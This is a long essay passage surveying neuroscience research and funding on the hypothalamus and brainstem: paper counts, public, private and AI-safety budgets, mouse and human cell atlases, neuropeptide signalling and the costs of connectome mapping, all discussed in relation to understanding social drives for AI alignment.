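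Only part of the research on pain and stress is about the hypothalamus and brainstem. Much pain research is about nerves in the body and spinal cord rather than the brain. The largest of the 175 clusters in *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* has 9,155 papers on pain from damaged nerves, and its themes are the spinal cord, supporting cells called glia, and receptors. Stress research is spread across the brain. The conference had 49 submissions on how stress affects the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, 39 on the hypothalamus and two neighbouring areas, and 16 on the brainstem and other regions.

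The same study of 175 clusters measured how often papers in each cluster cite papers in the others, and the results suggest that some of this knowledge rarely reaches other parts of the field. The molecular basis of learning in the hippocampus was one of the main hubs. One of the most isolated clusters was about how hormones and the autonomic nervous system, which controls the internal organs, regulate the heart and blood vessels. The study attributes this isolation to specialisation, which is plausible, and one cluster is not much evidence. But it fits Byrnes's complaint that people who think about algorithms rarely read about the hypothalamus.

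### From drives to social drives to rewards

Subcortical research is a poor proxy for research on drives because it includes work on the striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. A funder could spend its whole subcortical budget on those two regions and learn nothing new about drives.

Research on social drives is a small part of research on drives. The conference had 90 submissions on sexual, parental, social, defensive and aggressive behaviour, including only six on defence and aggression. It had about twelve times as many (1,075) on pain, stress, sleep, feeding and hormones, and nearly twice as many (161) on the primary visual cortex, a single area of the cortex. A broader count of research on social drives could add 35 submissions on social communication as a motivation and 76 on vocal and social communication, mostly in birds, for a total of 201. That is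 about a fifth of the number on the other drives.

Even most of those 201 submissions probably don't address Byrnes's main question, how the brain calculates reward. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on the effects of reward and practically none that deal directly with its calculation. His explanation is that experimenters can study the effects of reward using something rats like, such as cheese, and something they dislike, such as electric shocks, without knowing why rats like cheese.

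Another impression is "practically none", though that depends on what counts as "directly". Cao and colleagues' work on hunger, hormones and attacks on pups comes close, since it traces how two bodily states combine in one small brain area to change a social behaviour. But it explains an action, and a reward function would also need to specify how good or bad the outcome is for the mouse. An essay in The Transmitter on neuroscience and AI safety also identifies this gap, listing how brains balance competing sources of reward among the questions that matter for AI safety but that scientists have characterised poorly.

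Neuroscientists have paid attention to reward as a learning signal. Mind Hacks' *Fashions fade, style is eternal* (2012) quotes an analysis by Behrens and colleagues of which brain regions get imaging studies into leading journals. The midbrain and the lower part of the striatum did well by this measure, perhaps because of the "recent interest in reward prediction errors". These are the errors in the temporal-difference equation, so the midbrain, which Byrnes puts in the steering subsystem, may owe its popularity to its role in learning.

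### Public money

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $10.5 billion on neuroscience projects in 2024, up from $4.2 billion in 2008, according to Mesa's analysis of the agency's public database (*Establishing a baseline*, 2025). Neuroscience's share of NIH funding for outside research rose from 17.3 to 28.4 percent over the same period.

Mesa did not divide this money by brain region, and doing so would be hard because NIH sorts grants by research area, condition and disease. One could search grant descriptions in RePORTER, the agency's online search tool, but the results would depend on the search terms. A search for "hypothalamus" could miss a grant that mentions only the arcuate nucleus. A search for "hypothalamic" would include studies that measure stress hormones in blood and mention the "hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis" only in passing. A grant that compares the hypothalamus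 with the cortex would count in full for both. Dollar figures from such a search would look more precise than the paper counts but have the same weaknesses.

The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, which NIH launched in 2013 to develop new technology for studying the brain, varies widely from year to year. It was $680 million in fiscal year 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports $429 million for 2026. Nearly all of the variation comes from temporary funding under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that provided $450 million in 2023, $91 million in 2025 and $195 million in 2026.

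That source of funding ends after the 2026 fiscal year. If Congress kept the rest of the BRAIN Initiative's funding level, the programme would have about $234 million. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* describes a letter in which 150 organisations asked for $468 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

Some of the initiative's money goes to maps of the whole brain, which include the hypothalamus and brainstem without anyone having to argue for them. For example, the NeMO Archive (2025), which stores data from NIH's cell atlas programme, lists a project to catalogue the cells of the entire adult brain in humans and other primates.

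Wiring maps have been more lopsided. MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) mapped about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and its sponsors hoped to learn something useful for AI. A commenter on Byrnes's post says the map covers more than 500 million synapses and comes with recordings of activity from over 70,000 neurons. IFP, which proposes a different mapping project, calls cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex like this one "scientifically dazzling" but of little strategic use. No comparable programme has mapped a mammal's drive circuits.

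Public funding for this research has become less dependable. NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years (The Transmitter, *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, 2025). One reason is a rule that made the agency pay for several years of some projects at once, which left less money for new ones. Connectome teams at several sites also lost federal money because of the government's cuts to Harvard, according to a headline in The Transmitter's *Funding and policy*.

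### Private money

Private funders made several large commitments while public budgets were shrinking or uncertain, and some of these funders want to use what they learn about the brain to build AI.

The Astera Institute, a philanthropic research organisation, hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, known for working out how the brain represents faces. According to Astera (2025), finding the brain's computational principles would provide "a new framework for AGI". Two months after hiring Tsao, the institute hired Dileep George to run its AGI research alongside her programme (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). George is one of the theorists Byrnes expects to agree with much of his account of the cortex.

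Flourish, a startup that a former Amazon executive and a neuroscientist founded in 2025, wants to build AI that uses far less energy than language models do. It plans an in-house laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many scientists think are important for how the cortex processes information. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years, which is as long as the proposed connectome programme would run.

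The Allen Institute, which has produced many of the cell atlases that neuroscientists use, started a $400 million programme on brain disease in June 2026. Its researchers will try to find out which cells fail first in each of five diseases and whether treating those cells can delay the rest of the damage (Rice, 2026, *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*).

| Date | Who | Amount | Stated aim |
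|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Astera, under Doris Tsao | $600 million or more over ten years | Explain conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour |
| February 2026 | Astera, under Dileep George | Over $1 billion over ten years | Develop safe, efficient and aligned AGI from brain-inspired designs |
| Fiscal year 2026 | NIH BRAIN Initiative | $429 million for one year | Develop technology for brain research |
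| June 2026 | Flourish | $500 million in one funding round | Build energy-efficient AI, partly by studying cortical columns |
| June 2026 | Allen Institute, Brain Health | $400 million over 14 years | Treat Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's, ALS and Lewy body dementia |

These amounts shouldn't be added together because they cover different periods, and investors in Flourish expect a return, which donors to the Allen Institute do not. It is also unclear from McCaleb's announcement whether Astera's billion includes the earlier $600 million.

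None of the five has social drives as its main aim, though Astera comes closest. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* asks, among many other questions, how "the self acquires motivations", and Astera's neuroscientists plan an atlas of what each brain region represents. But the problems McCaleb lists for the AGI team are adapting to new environments, organising memory, and working out which action earned a reward when feedback is rare. The last problem assumes the reward is already specified.

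McCaleb also says the work is good for safety, because systems built on biological principles could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". In Byrnes's model, building on those principles is only half of what is needed, because such a system would still depend on its reward function. Of these commitments, Astera's AGI programme and Flourish look most like the race that worries Byrnes, since both aim to build working AI from knowledge of how the brain learns.

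The Allen Institute's programme funds research on disease. The earliest target its researchers have found in Alzheimer's is a type of neuron in the cortex. They will also compare how Parkinson's and Huntington's affect the basal ganglia, partly to learn what a healthy circuit does. This work adds to spending on the learning subsystem, but little of it seems likely to reveal how the cortex learns. The Bezos family is contributing $100 million to the programme, about as much as Jeff Bezos put into Flourish.

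### AI safety money

Byrnes cites an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety research, including safety teams at AI companies, was about $150 million a year through 2024. He stresses that any total depends heavily on what counts as safety research. Some people would include all of Anthropic's spending, which he put at $5 billion a year and rising, while others think Anthropic makes the problem worse.

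Almost all of the $150 million goes to governance and to research on language models. By Byrnes's estimate, technical alignment research unrelated to language models gets well under 1 percent, or less than $1.5 million a year. Astera's neuroscience programme will have about 40 times that amount each year if it spends evenly over its ten years. Byrnes works in this field, so he has an interest in its growth, though he also says people with good ideas have a decent chance of finding money.

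The $1.5 million shows how little money comes from people who would choose projects for their value to AI safety. It does not measure all spending on social drives. It leaves out every laboratory that studies parenting or aggression on an ordinary science grant, and it includes alignment research that has nothing to do with the brain.

Safety researchers may find it hard to use medical funding for their work. Byrnes tried to find projects that would appeal to ordinary funders and also help with AGI safety, and he advises others against it. He came to think that blogging in his spare time, around a full-time job and two young children, was far more useful than his best compromise project would have been. This is one person's experience, and he was not running a laboratory. A neuroscientist who already studies maternal behaviour may not have to compromise much. But an obesity grant will fund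 experiments on appetite, not sympathy, even if the methods are similar.

### Neglected, or just difficult?

The steering subsystem does not look neglected relative to its volume. It makes up a tenth or less of the human brain in Byrnes's account, and it gets about 11 percent of the mentions in The Transmitter's top 20 regions, excluding the two regions that fit neither side. But it looks much more neglected when measured by the number of separate things to explain. If Byrnes is right about the hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits, a discovery about thirst may not help explain sympathy, so 2,600 papers are few for the number of circuits, and many of them are about the same ones.

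Counts of papers and dollars don't show why the hypothalamus and brainstem are neglected. Researchers might find the subject dull or unhelpful to their careers, or they might have tried it and got nowhere. Byrnes says they mostly "can't be bothered" to measure all these circuits unless a well-studied disease gives them a reason. If so, a modest amount of money could pay for a lot of work that nobody has attempted. But Byrnes also thinks these regions are objectively harder to understand than the cortex. If he is right, much of the neglect may be a sensible response to that difficulty.

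Hunger is a better guide to what funding can achieve than any of the ratios. Byrnes says there is already abundant data on hunger because of obesity. If neuroscientists can explain, step by step, how the hypothalamus makes food less rewarding to a full animal, donors have some reason to hope for a similar explanation of sympathy. If they can't, explaining sympathy will probably take even longer, because an experimenter can weigh how much a mouse eats but has no similarly simple way to measure how much it cares about another mouse.

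## What cell atlases and neuropeptide maps can show

To explain a drive step by step, neuroscientists need to know which cell types take part. Cell atlases list the brain's cell types, and in mammals these atlases are much closer to complete than wiring maps are. Ten papers published in December 2023 together catalogue the cells of the adult mouse brain. The work took six years and drew on 32 million cells, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (2023).

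### How researchers make an atlas

All the neurons in a mouse carry essentially the same genes, but each kind uses a different selection of them. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so researchers can identify those genes by counting the RNA molecules inside the cell.

Researchers first have to separate the cells. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sliced fresh brains, cut out one region at a time, loosened the tissue with an enzyme and drew it through narrower and narrower pipettes to free single cells. Many cells do not survive this, especially large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) froze the brains and extracted only the nuclei, which hold enough RNA to identify a cell. They took nuclei from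 92 places in the brains of 55 mice.

A machine then traps each cell or nucleus in its own droplet and tags all the RNA inside with a short barcode unique to that droplet. The researchers can sequence all the RNA together and use the barcodes to work out which cell each piece came from. The result is a huge table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count in each box.

Some of the rows are misleading. If two cells end up in one droplet, they share a row that looks like an undiscovered cell type with features of both. A damaged cell can also look like a new type, because it has leaked some of its RNA. Yao and colleagues profiled about 7 million cells and kept only about 4 million.

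Next, a program groups similar rows. The one Langlieb and colleagues wrote picks out the genes whose activity varies more than chance would explain, links each cell to the 50 cells most like it, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. It then repeats the process within each group, choosing new genes each time, because genes that separate the cortex from the hypothalamus may be useless for telling two hypothalamic neurons apart. It stops splitting when the resulting groups no longer each have at least three marker genes that set them apart from the other. A marker gene must be detected in under 10 percent of the cells in one group and be clearly more common in the other. Atlas makers call the final groups clusters, and often treat each cluster as a cell type.

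Taking the tissue apart destroys the record of where each cell was. In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead mapped cells in thin slices of intact brain. They used fluorescent probes to count the RNA of more than 1,100 genes in about 10 million cells, then matched each cell to the most similar of the 5,322 clusters that Yao and colleagues had defined. They found 5,275 of those clusters, but could not match about a quarter of the cells confidently enough to use them.

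### Where the clusters are

Yao and colleagues found 5,322 clusters, 98 percent of them neuronal, and Langlieb and colleagues found 4,998, of which 97 percent are neuronal. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two teams used different mice, chemistry and rules for when to stop splitting clusters.

Yao and colleagues also grouped their 5,322 clusters into 1,201 supertypes, the supertypes into 338 subclasses, and the subclasses into 34 classes. The counts below are for neurons in six large groups, which overlap a little. The extended amygdala is a set of areas near the hypothalamus with closely related cells.

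| Group of neurons | Classes | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas (excitatory) | 4 | 38 | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and nearby areas (inhibitory) | 7 | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 6 | 73 | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and habenula (excitatory) | 2 | 10 | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain (excitatory, serotonin and dopamine) | 6 | 84 | 1,431 |
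| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum (inhibitory) | 4 | 75 | 1,040 |

The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most clusters, and heavier sampling doesn't explain this. Yao and colleagues sampled far more cells from the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas, which together take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major part of the mouse brain, but found only a moderate number of clusters there. Langlieb and colleagues found the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla.

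The contrast shrinks as the categories get broader, because the clusters deep in the brain are more alike. In the table, the excitatory group from the midbrain and hindbrain has 2.8 times as many clusters as the one from the cortex, but only 2.2 times as many subclasses and 1.5 times as many classes. Yao and colleagues describe the lower part of the brain as having more neuron types than the upper part, with smaller differences between them.

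They also found more clusters in a single area of cortex than in many of the small nuclei (compact groups of neurons) of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The deep regions have high totals largely because each nucleus tends to have its own clusters, while neighbouring areas of cortex share theirs. Zhang and colleagues found more variety among neighbouring cells in the deep regions, but they counted subclasses, not clusters.

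This arrangement helps anyone studying a drive. Of the clusters that Langlieb and colleagues could place in the brain, 60 percent were confined to three or fewer small regions. For 93 percent of all their cell types, they also found a short combination of genes, typically three, that no other type shares. Experimenters can use such combinations to build genetic tools that target one type of neuron in a living animal and not its neighbours.

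### Chen and Macosko's scaling laws

Chen and Macosko, who both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, think Byrnes's two subsystems explain why the deep regions have so many types. They compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there, and described the relationship as a power law:

T = c × N^α

Here T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, c is a constant and α is the exponent. The equation gives a straight line with slope α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. If α is 1, a region with twice as many neurons has twice as many types. Chen and Macosko put α below 1 for the learning subsystem, so types increase more slowly than neurons, and above 1 for the steering subsystem, so types increase faster.

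Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.3 for learning regions and 1.2 for steering regions, and that a small region of either kind has 100,000 neurons of 100 types, an average of 1,000 neurons per type. A learning region with ten times as many neurons would have about 200 types, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and would average about 5,000 neurons per type. A steering region of that size would have nearly 1,600 types, because 10^1.2 is about 16, and would average about 630 neurons per type.

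Chen and Macosko explain the low exponent by proposing that the cortex consists of many copies of a few small circuits, and that a larger cortex has more copies. They compare this to enlarging an artificial neural network, which gives it more capacity without changing the code. This could also explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only about six million years. The growth would have required the cells that produce cortical neurons to multiply more, but not many new cell types.

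Chen and Macosko argue that steering regions cannot grow this way because each job needs its own machinery. Their example is swallowing, for which a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing (so that food does not enter the airway) and for what is in the mouth and stomach. Extra copies of this circuit would not help an animal vomit or sneeze. Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new cell types in these regions because an animal with the right reflex does not have to learn by dangerous trial and error.

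The evidence for the exponent above 1 needs more careful interpretation than the evidence for the one below 1. If a brain region were made of separate nuclei, each with 10,000 neurons and 20 types of its own, two nuclei would have 20,000 neurons and 40 types, and ten would have 100,000 neurons and 200 types, so α would be exactly 1. Specialised circuits alone therefore explain why the number of types grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but not why it grows faster. Faster growth would mean that larger regions have more types per neuron, and the size of this effect could depend on where anatomists draw the boundaries between regions.

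The comparison is also between regions of one species, so it does not directly show what happens when a hypothalamus evolves to be larger. Chen and Macosko's explanation, however, is partly about that evolutionary change.

Their paper isn't an independent confirmation of Byrnes's model either, because they credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. They also thank Marblestone for helpful conversations. The atlas data are more independent, because the teams that collected them were cataloguing the whole brain rather than testing Byrnes's theory.

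### From cell types to drives

Even if evolution built thousands of special cell types into the steering subsystem, animals may not have thousands of innate drives, or even hundreds. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as a reward function with a great many dimensions, but they do not say that each cell type has its own drive. They point to rodent experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation.

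The number of types depends partly on the rule researchers choose for separating them. Yao and colleagues normally required at least eight genes to differ clearly in expression between any two clusters. Two groups of neurons that differed in five genes would count as one type under this rule, but as two if the minimum were four.

They did relax the rule for some cells in the hindbrain, where differences between neurons are subtler. Judging by their scoring system, the looser minimum was four genes. This doesn't explain why the hindbrain looks so diverse. Re-sorting these cells, along with some non-neuronal ones, raised the total by only 91 clusters, from 5,200 to 5,291, while the midbrain and hindbrain have well over 2,000. The count for these regions could even be too low, because so many of their large neurons died during preparation.

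A stricter rule for separating clusters across the whole brain would matter more, and it would merge clusters fastest in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, where they are most alike. These deep regions also have the most subclasses, so the general pattern is probably real, but the count of 5,322 clusters depends on the rule used.

Some clusters may not have real boundaries. Zhang and colleagues found that most subclasses contain clusters that blend into one another, and that gene activity changes gradually from the hypothalamus through the midbrain to the hindbrain. Dividing a gradient into ten types is no more correct than dividing it into five. This fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's description of the steering regions as collections of "highly discrete, bespoke" types. The cortex and striatum also contain gradients, so all the counts are less certain, not only the ones that favour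 Byrnes.

A cluster can also reflect what a cell is doing at the time rather than its type. A neuron changes its gene activity when it fires a lot, and hormones or hunger could change it too. Yao and colleagues checked whether time of day mattered by collecting more than a million cells during the mice's dark phase. It made little difference to their classification, but they warn that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type". Langlieb and colleagues want data from animals facing different challenges, to find out which clusters are fixed during development and which can change in adulthood.

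We could not work out the number of drives even from a perfect count of neuron types. The swallowing circuit needs several types of neuron but does not make an animal want anything. The retina, which Chen and Macosko discuss as the classic success of cell typing, has dozens of neuron types that all serve vision. A drive such as thirst might need separate types to detect salt in the blood, compare it with recent drinking and adjust the reward for water, and one of those types might also take part in hunger. Much of the midbrain and hindbrain handles movement, breathing and the senses, so many of the cell clusters found there probably have nothing to do with reward.

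The atlases do support a more modest claim, that the genome specifies far more varied hardware in the steering regions than their size would suggest. Byrnes's model predicts this variety, and it fits his view that researchers will have to study these circuits one by one. The atlases do not show how many of the circuits matter for compassion.

Atlases can also narrow the search for social drives by identifying cells that differ between the sexes. Yao and colleagues found 26 clusters whose cells came mostly from one sex, five of them almost exclusively. Most of the 26 are in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain, the pallidum and parts of the amygdala. Male and female mice differ in how they mate, fight and treat pups, so these clusters are obvious candidates for experiments.

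### From mice to people, and from adults to embryos

*A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, published in 2025, presents a detailed atlas called HYPOMAP. The atlas combines nuclei extracted from the frozen tissue of eight donors with existing data from three more, for a total of 433,369 nuclei. It also uses nine tissue slices to show where the cell types lie.

HYPOMAP has 452 clusters at the finest of its five levels, compared with 1,404 in the atlas of the mouse hypothalamus and extended amygdala. The lower count isn't evidence that people have simpler drives, because the two atlases cover different areas and split their clusters by different rules, and HYPOMAP's level of detail was chosen to suit its comparisons.

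Their comparison with mice is more informative. *From identity to function*, a review by members of the same team, compares neurons from three nuclei of the hypothalamus that both species' atlases cover well. In these nuclei, 33 percent of the human clusters were human-specific, so someone who worked out every circuit there in a mouse would still be missing them. The three nuclei do not include the medial preoptic area, which is important for parenting, so the figure for social drives could be higher or lower. A human-specific cluster might also do the same job as a mouse cluster while using different genes.

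The 33 percent figure also bears on a disagreement about evolution. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower part of the brain has many dedicated cell types because it handles survival, and that these types "have not changed markedly during evolution", while the upper part diversified faster. Chen and Macosko believe nearly the opposite, that learning regions have kept roughly the same number of types while steering regions have continued to gain new ones. The large share of human-specific clusters in the hypothalamus seems to favour Chen and Macosko, though a fair test would make the same comparison in the cortex. If they are right, people who want to copy human compassion have a reason to worry, because the parts of the brain that matter most for that goal would differ most between species.

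Genetic studies can also help connect the mouse atlases with people. Langlieb and colleagues took genes that large human studies had associated with 16 traits and illnesses, and looked for mouse cell types that use those genes unusually heavily. For autism, they found only two such types of neuron. One is in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, part of the extended amygdala with a well-established role in social interaction, and the other is in a midbrain area that processes sound. This result suggests where to look, but it does not show that either type of neuron causes autism, or what the neurons do in people without it.

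Atlases of the developing brain could also help separate what the genome specifies from what experience adds. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced the first drafts of such atlases in 12 papers by an international group. Its scientists contributed to three of them. One traced the development of inhibitory neurons in the front part of the mouse brain, using more than 1.2 million cells, and found that some keep developing long after birth. Another followed more than 770,000 cells in the mouse visual cortex and found that new cell types continue to appear after birth, particularly around when the eyes open.

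The third, *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, found that each area of the cortex has a characteristic mixture of neurons, and that this mixture depends partly on whether the animal can see. This helps explain how areas of cortex can differ while sharing most of their cell types. It also fits Chen and Macosko's view that what a piece of cortex does depends mostly on its input, though gene activity is weak evidence about connections. Many of the boundaries that anatomists had drawn between areas of cortex, using evidence such as their connections, did not match any change in cell types in Zhang and colleagues' atlas.

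These three papers are mostly about the parts of the brain that learn. Someone interested in drives would want the same kind of study of the hypothalamus, one that includes animals raised alone, to see which cell types appear without social experience.

### Signals outside the wiring

A neuron usually signals by releasing a small molecule, such as glutamate, that crosses a synapse and acts on the next neuron within milliseconds. To signal with neuropeptides, the neuron makes a long protein, cuts it into shorter peptides and stores them in small packets. Once released, the peptides can drift away from the synapse and attach to receptors on other cells. Most of these receptors start chemical changes that alter how the cell responds to its other inputs, sometimes for minutes, rather than making it fire directly.

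Suppose neuron A releases oxytocin. It has a synapse onto neuron B, which has no oxytocin receptors. It has no contact with neuron C, which has many. The wiring diagram shows a connection from A to B and nothing between A and C, although A's oxytocin affects only C.

Gene data can fill some of this gap, because a cell needs one gene to make a peptide and another to make its receptor. Researchers start with a list of peptides and the receptors they are known to activate. For each cell type, they record which peptides it makes and which it can detect. They can then count the possible signals from type i to type j:

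S(i, j) = sum over all peptides p of M(i, p) × D(j, p)

M(i, p) is 1 if type i makes peptide p and 0 otherwise, and D(j, p) is 1 if type j has a receptor for p and 0 otherwise. If type i makes oxytocin and two other peptides, and type j can detect only oxytocin, S is 1. If type j can detect none of the three, S is 0.

In 2023, researchers published such a map for the worm *C. elegans*. The worm is unusually well suited to this because it has only 302 neurons, biologists can recognise each one from animal to animal, and its synaptic wiring was already known. In the mouse atlases, the same method connects cell types rather than individual neurons, and a single type may contain thousands of cells.

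It also connects most cell types to many others. Langlieb and colleagues listed 65 genes that produce neuropeptides with known receptors. About 4,000 of their cell types (80.9 percent) make at least one neuropeptide, and 91.6 percent have receptors for more than three. Yao and colleagues found in their own data that about 79 percent of clusters make at least one. Because so many cell types could signal to each other, a possible signal between two of them is very weak evidence that they communicate.

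Peptides that only a few cell types make are more useful, because the list of possible senders is short and researchers can concentrate on finding the receivers. Oxytocin and vasopressin, which neuroscientists have long linked to social behaviour, each come from one or a few clusters in Yao and colleagues' atlas, whereas dozens or hundreds of clusters make common peptides such as somatostatin. Langlieb and colleagues found that hypothalamic neurons are more likely than others to make a rare neuropeptide. They are no more likely to make neuropeptides in general, although neuroscientists have traditionally associated them with the hypothalamus, where many were discovered.

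Langlieb and colleagues found the gene *Cartpt* active in 232 types of neuron in the hypothalamus and midbrain. Surprisingly, the receptor the researchers pair with the gene's peptide appears almost only in the brain's immune cells. If the pairing is right, these neurons signal to cells that a map of connections between neurons would leave out.

Zhang and colleagues tried to narrow down the possible signals using the cells' locations. They counted how often cells of two types lie next to each other, then simulated moving every cell a short random distance and counted again. If the real count was higher than chance, they checked whether neighbouring pairs used matching signal and receptor genes more heavily than distant pairs. They found several hundred pairs of subclasses that probably interact, many involving blood vessels, immune cells or other non-neuronal cells.

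This works for signals that travel from one cell body to the next, but less well for peptides that affect social behaviour. A neuron in the hypothalamus may send a long fibre to another region and release its peptide there, but the atlas records only where the cell body is. To find out where the peptide goes, researchers would have to trace the fibre or detect the peptide itself. Gene activity also does not show how much peptide a cell makes, when the cell releases it or how far it spreads.

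GLP-1, the peptide that drugs such as semaglutide imitate, shows how little a list of receivers can explain. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have its receptor. In separate animal experiments, researchers found that GLP-1 causes aversion to nicotine in one circuit, reduces relapse to cocaine in another and makes alcohol less rewarding in a third. An atlas can show that all these circuits have the receptor, but researchers had to experiment on each circuit to learn what GLP-1 does there.

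### What the same parts could compute

The same list of parts can fit very different drives. Suppose that, in the area where Cao and colleagues studied attacks on pups, an atlas showed one type of neuron with receptors for a hunger signal, h, and a reproductive hormone, r. The neuron's effect on aggression could be h + r, so either signal alone would make the mouse somewhat more aggressive. If it were h × r, neither signal would have an effect without the other. It could also be h − r, so the hormone would protect pups from a hungry mother.

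The atlas would look identical in all three cases, because the receptor genes are the same. But an engineer who copied the wrong formula into a reward function would build a machine that behaves quite differently. A more detailed atlas of the same kind would not show which formula is right, because that depends on how strongly each signal acts, how the neuron combines the signals and how the cells that receive its output respond.

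Hongkui Zeng, who led the atlas by Yao and colleagues, called the 2023 atlases a "parts list". Her colleagues told her that working out what the 5,000 cell types do, and how they change in disease, would keep neuroscientists busy for the next 20 years. This was an offhand remark, not a forecast, but if it is right, the work will finish in about 2043, three years after even Erdil's median date for full automation.

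## Mapping the wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem

To find out how those 5,000 cell types work together, neuroscientists also need to know which neurons connect to which. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called an axon, which can run from one end of the brain to the other. Axons and dendrites are packed tightly together. Even at its best, an ordinary light microscope blurs details closer than 200 to 300 nanometres, so neighbouring fibres can't be told apart. Researchers get around this by using electrons instead of light or by expanding the brain tissue.

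### Cutting the brain into slices

Electron microscopy is the older and better tested method. Researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, which scatter electrons. They then have to expose it layer by layer, because electrons do not penetrate far. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to cut the tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and image them one at a time. The other is to scan the top of a solid block, shave off that layer and scan the next one.

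The MICrONS researchers first cut their cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex into about 28,000 slices, according to Princeton University (2025). Once the slices are imaged, software lines up the images into a three-dimensional stack and traces each neuron through it. Google's tracing program starts from a single pixel and finds all the others in the same object, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone*. Other programs look for synapses and record which two neurons meet at each one. The finished connectome is a list of these pairs, along with the shape of every neuron.

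Lost or damaged slices can ruin this process because the software cannot match the axons on one side of the gap to those on the other. The MICrONS volume ended up in two pieces, and *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* covers only the larger one, which is about half a millimetre from front to back. According to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), nobody has traced neurons through sliced tissue that measures even one millimetre in all three dimensions. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

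Imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 20 electron microscopes running day and night for five years. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that each microscope costs several million dollars and needs a room free of vibration. The images would fill about 500 petabytes and cost more than $1 billion to store in the cloud, so Payne (2024) expects in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that software will have to compress the data as it comes off the microscopes.

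### Why people still have to check the tracing

Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons into one (a merge error). A single merge error could make a neuron that responds to hunger appear to connect to a circuit for aggression. People therefore check and correct the tracing by hand, which neuroscientists call proofreading.

Proofreading costs far more than the microscopes. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British medical research charity Wellcome, estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would have taken about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, experts who checked a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 245 million hours, or about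 120,000 years of full-time work, which supports Wellcome's estimate.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites Wellcome's estimates that mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading and $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Payne says proofreading makes up more than 95 percent of the total cost. By his own figures, which also include $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer, the share is between 86 and 95 percent. Either way, mapping a mouse brain cheaply will require eliminating most of the proofreading.

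Google may have got rid of a lot of it already. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, added millions of artificial neuron shapes to the examples that Google's tracing model learns from, and its errors fell by 4.4 percent. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. They do not say how long the whole job would take, but if proofreading time falls in proportion to the number of errors, their figure implies a total:

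157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

That is about a twenty-eighth of Wellcome's estimate. The smaller figure may be too low for the hypothalamus and brainstem, because Januszewski and Rieger measured errors on axons from mouse cortex, and software trained on cortex may do worse elsewhere. They also say that human checking is still the slowest step. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) agree in *ConnectomeBench2*, and have released more than 716,000 expert corrections from fly, fish, mouse and human tissue so that others can train models to make such corrections.

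### Making the brain bigger

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can distinguish fibres that were too close together to separate. Researchers soak a slice of brain in the chemicals for a gel that contains the absorbent ingredient in nappies. They attach the brain's proteins to the gel as it sets, loosen the tissue with heat and chemicals, and add water. The gel swells and carries the proteins apart, while keeping them in roughly the same arrangement.

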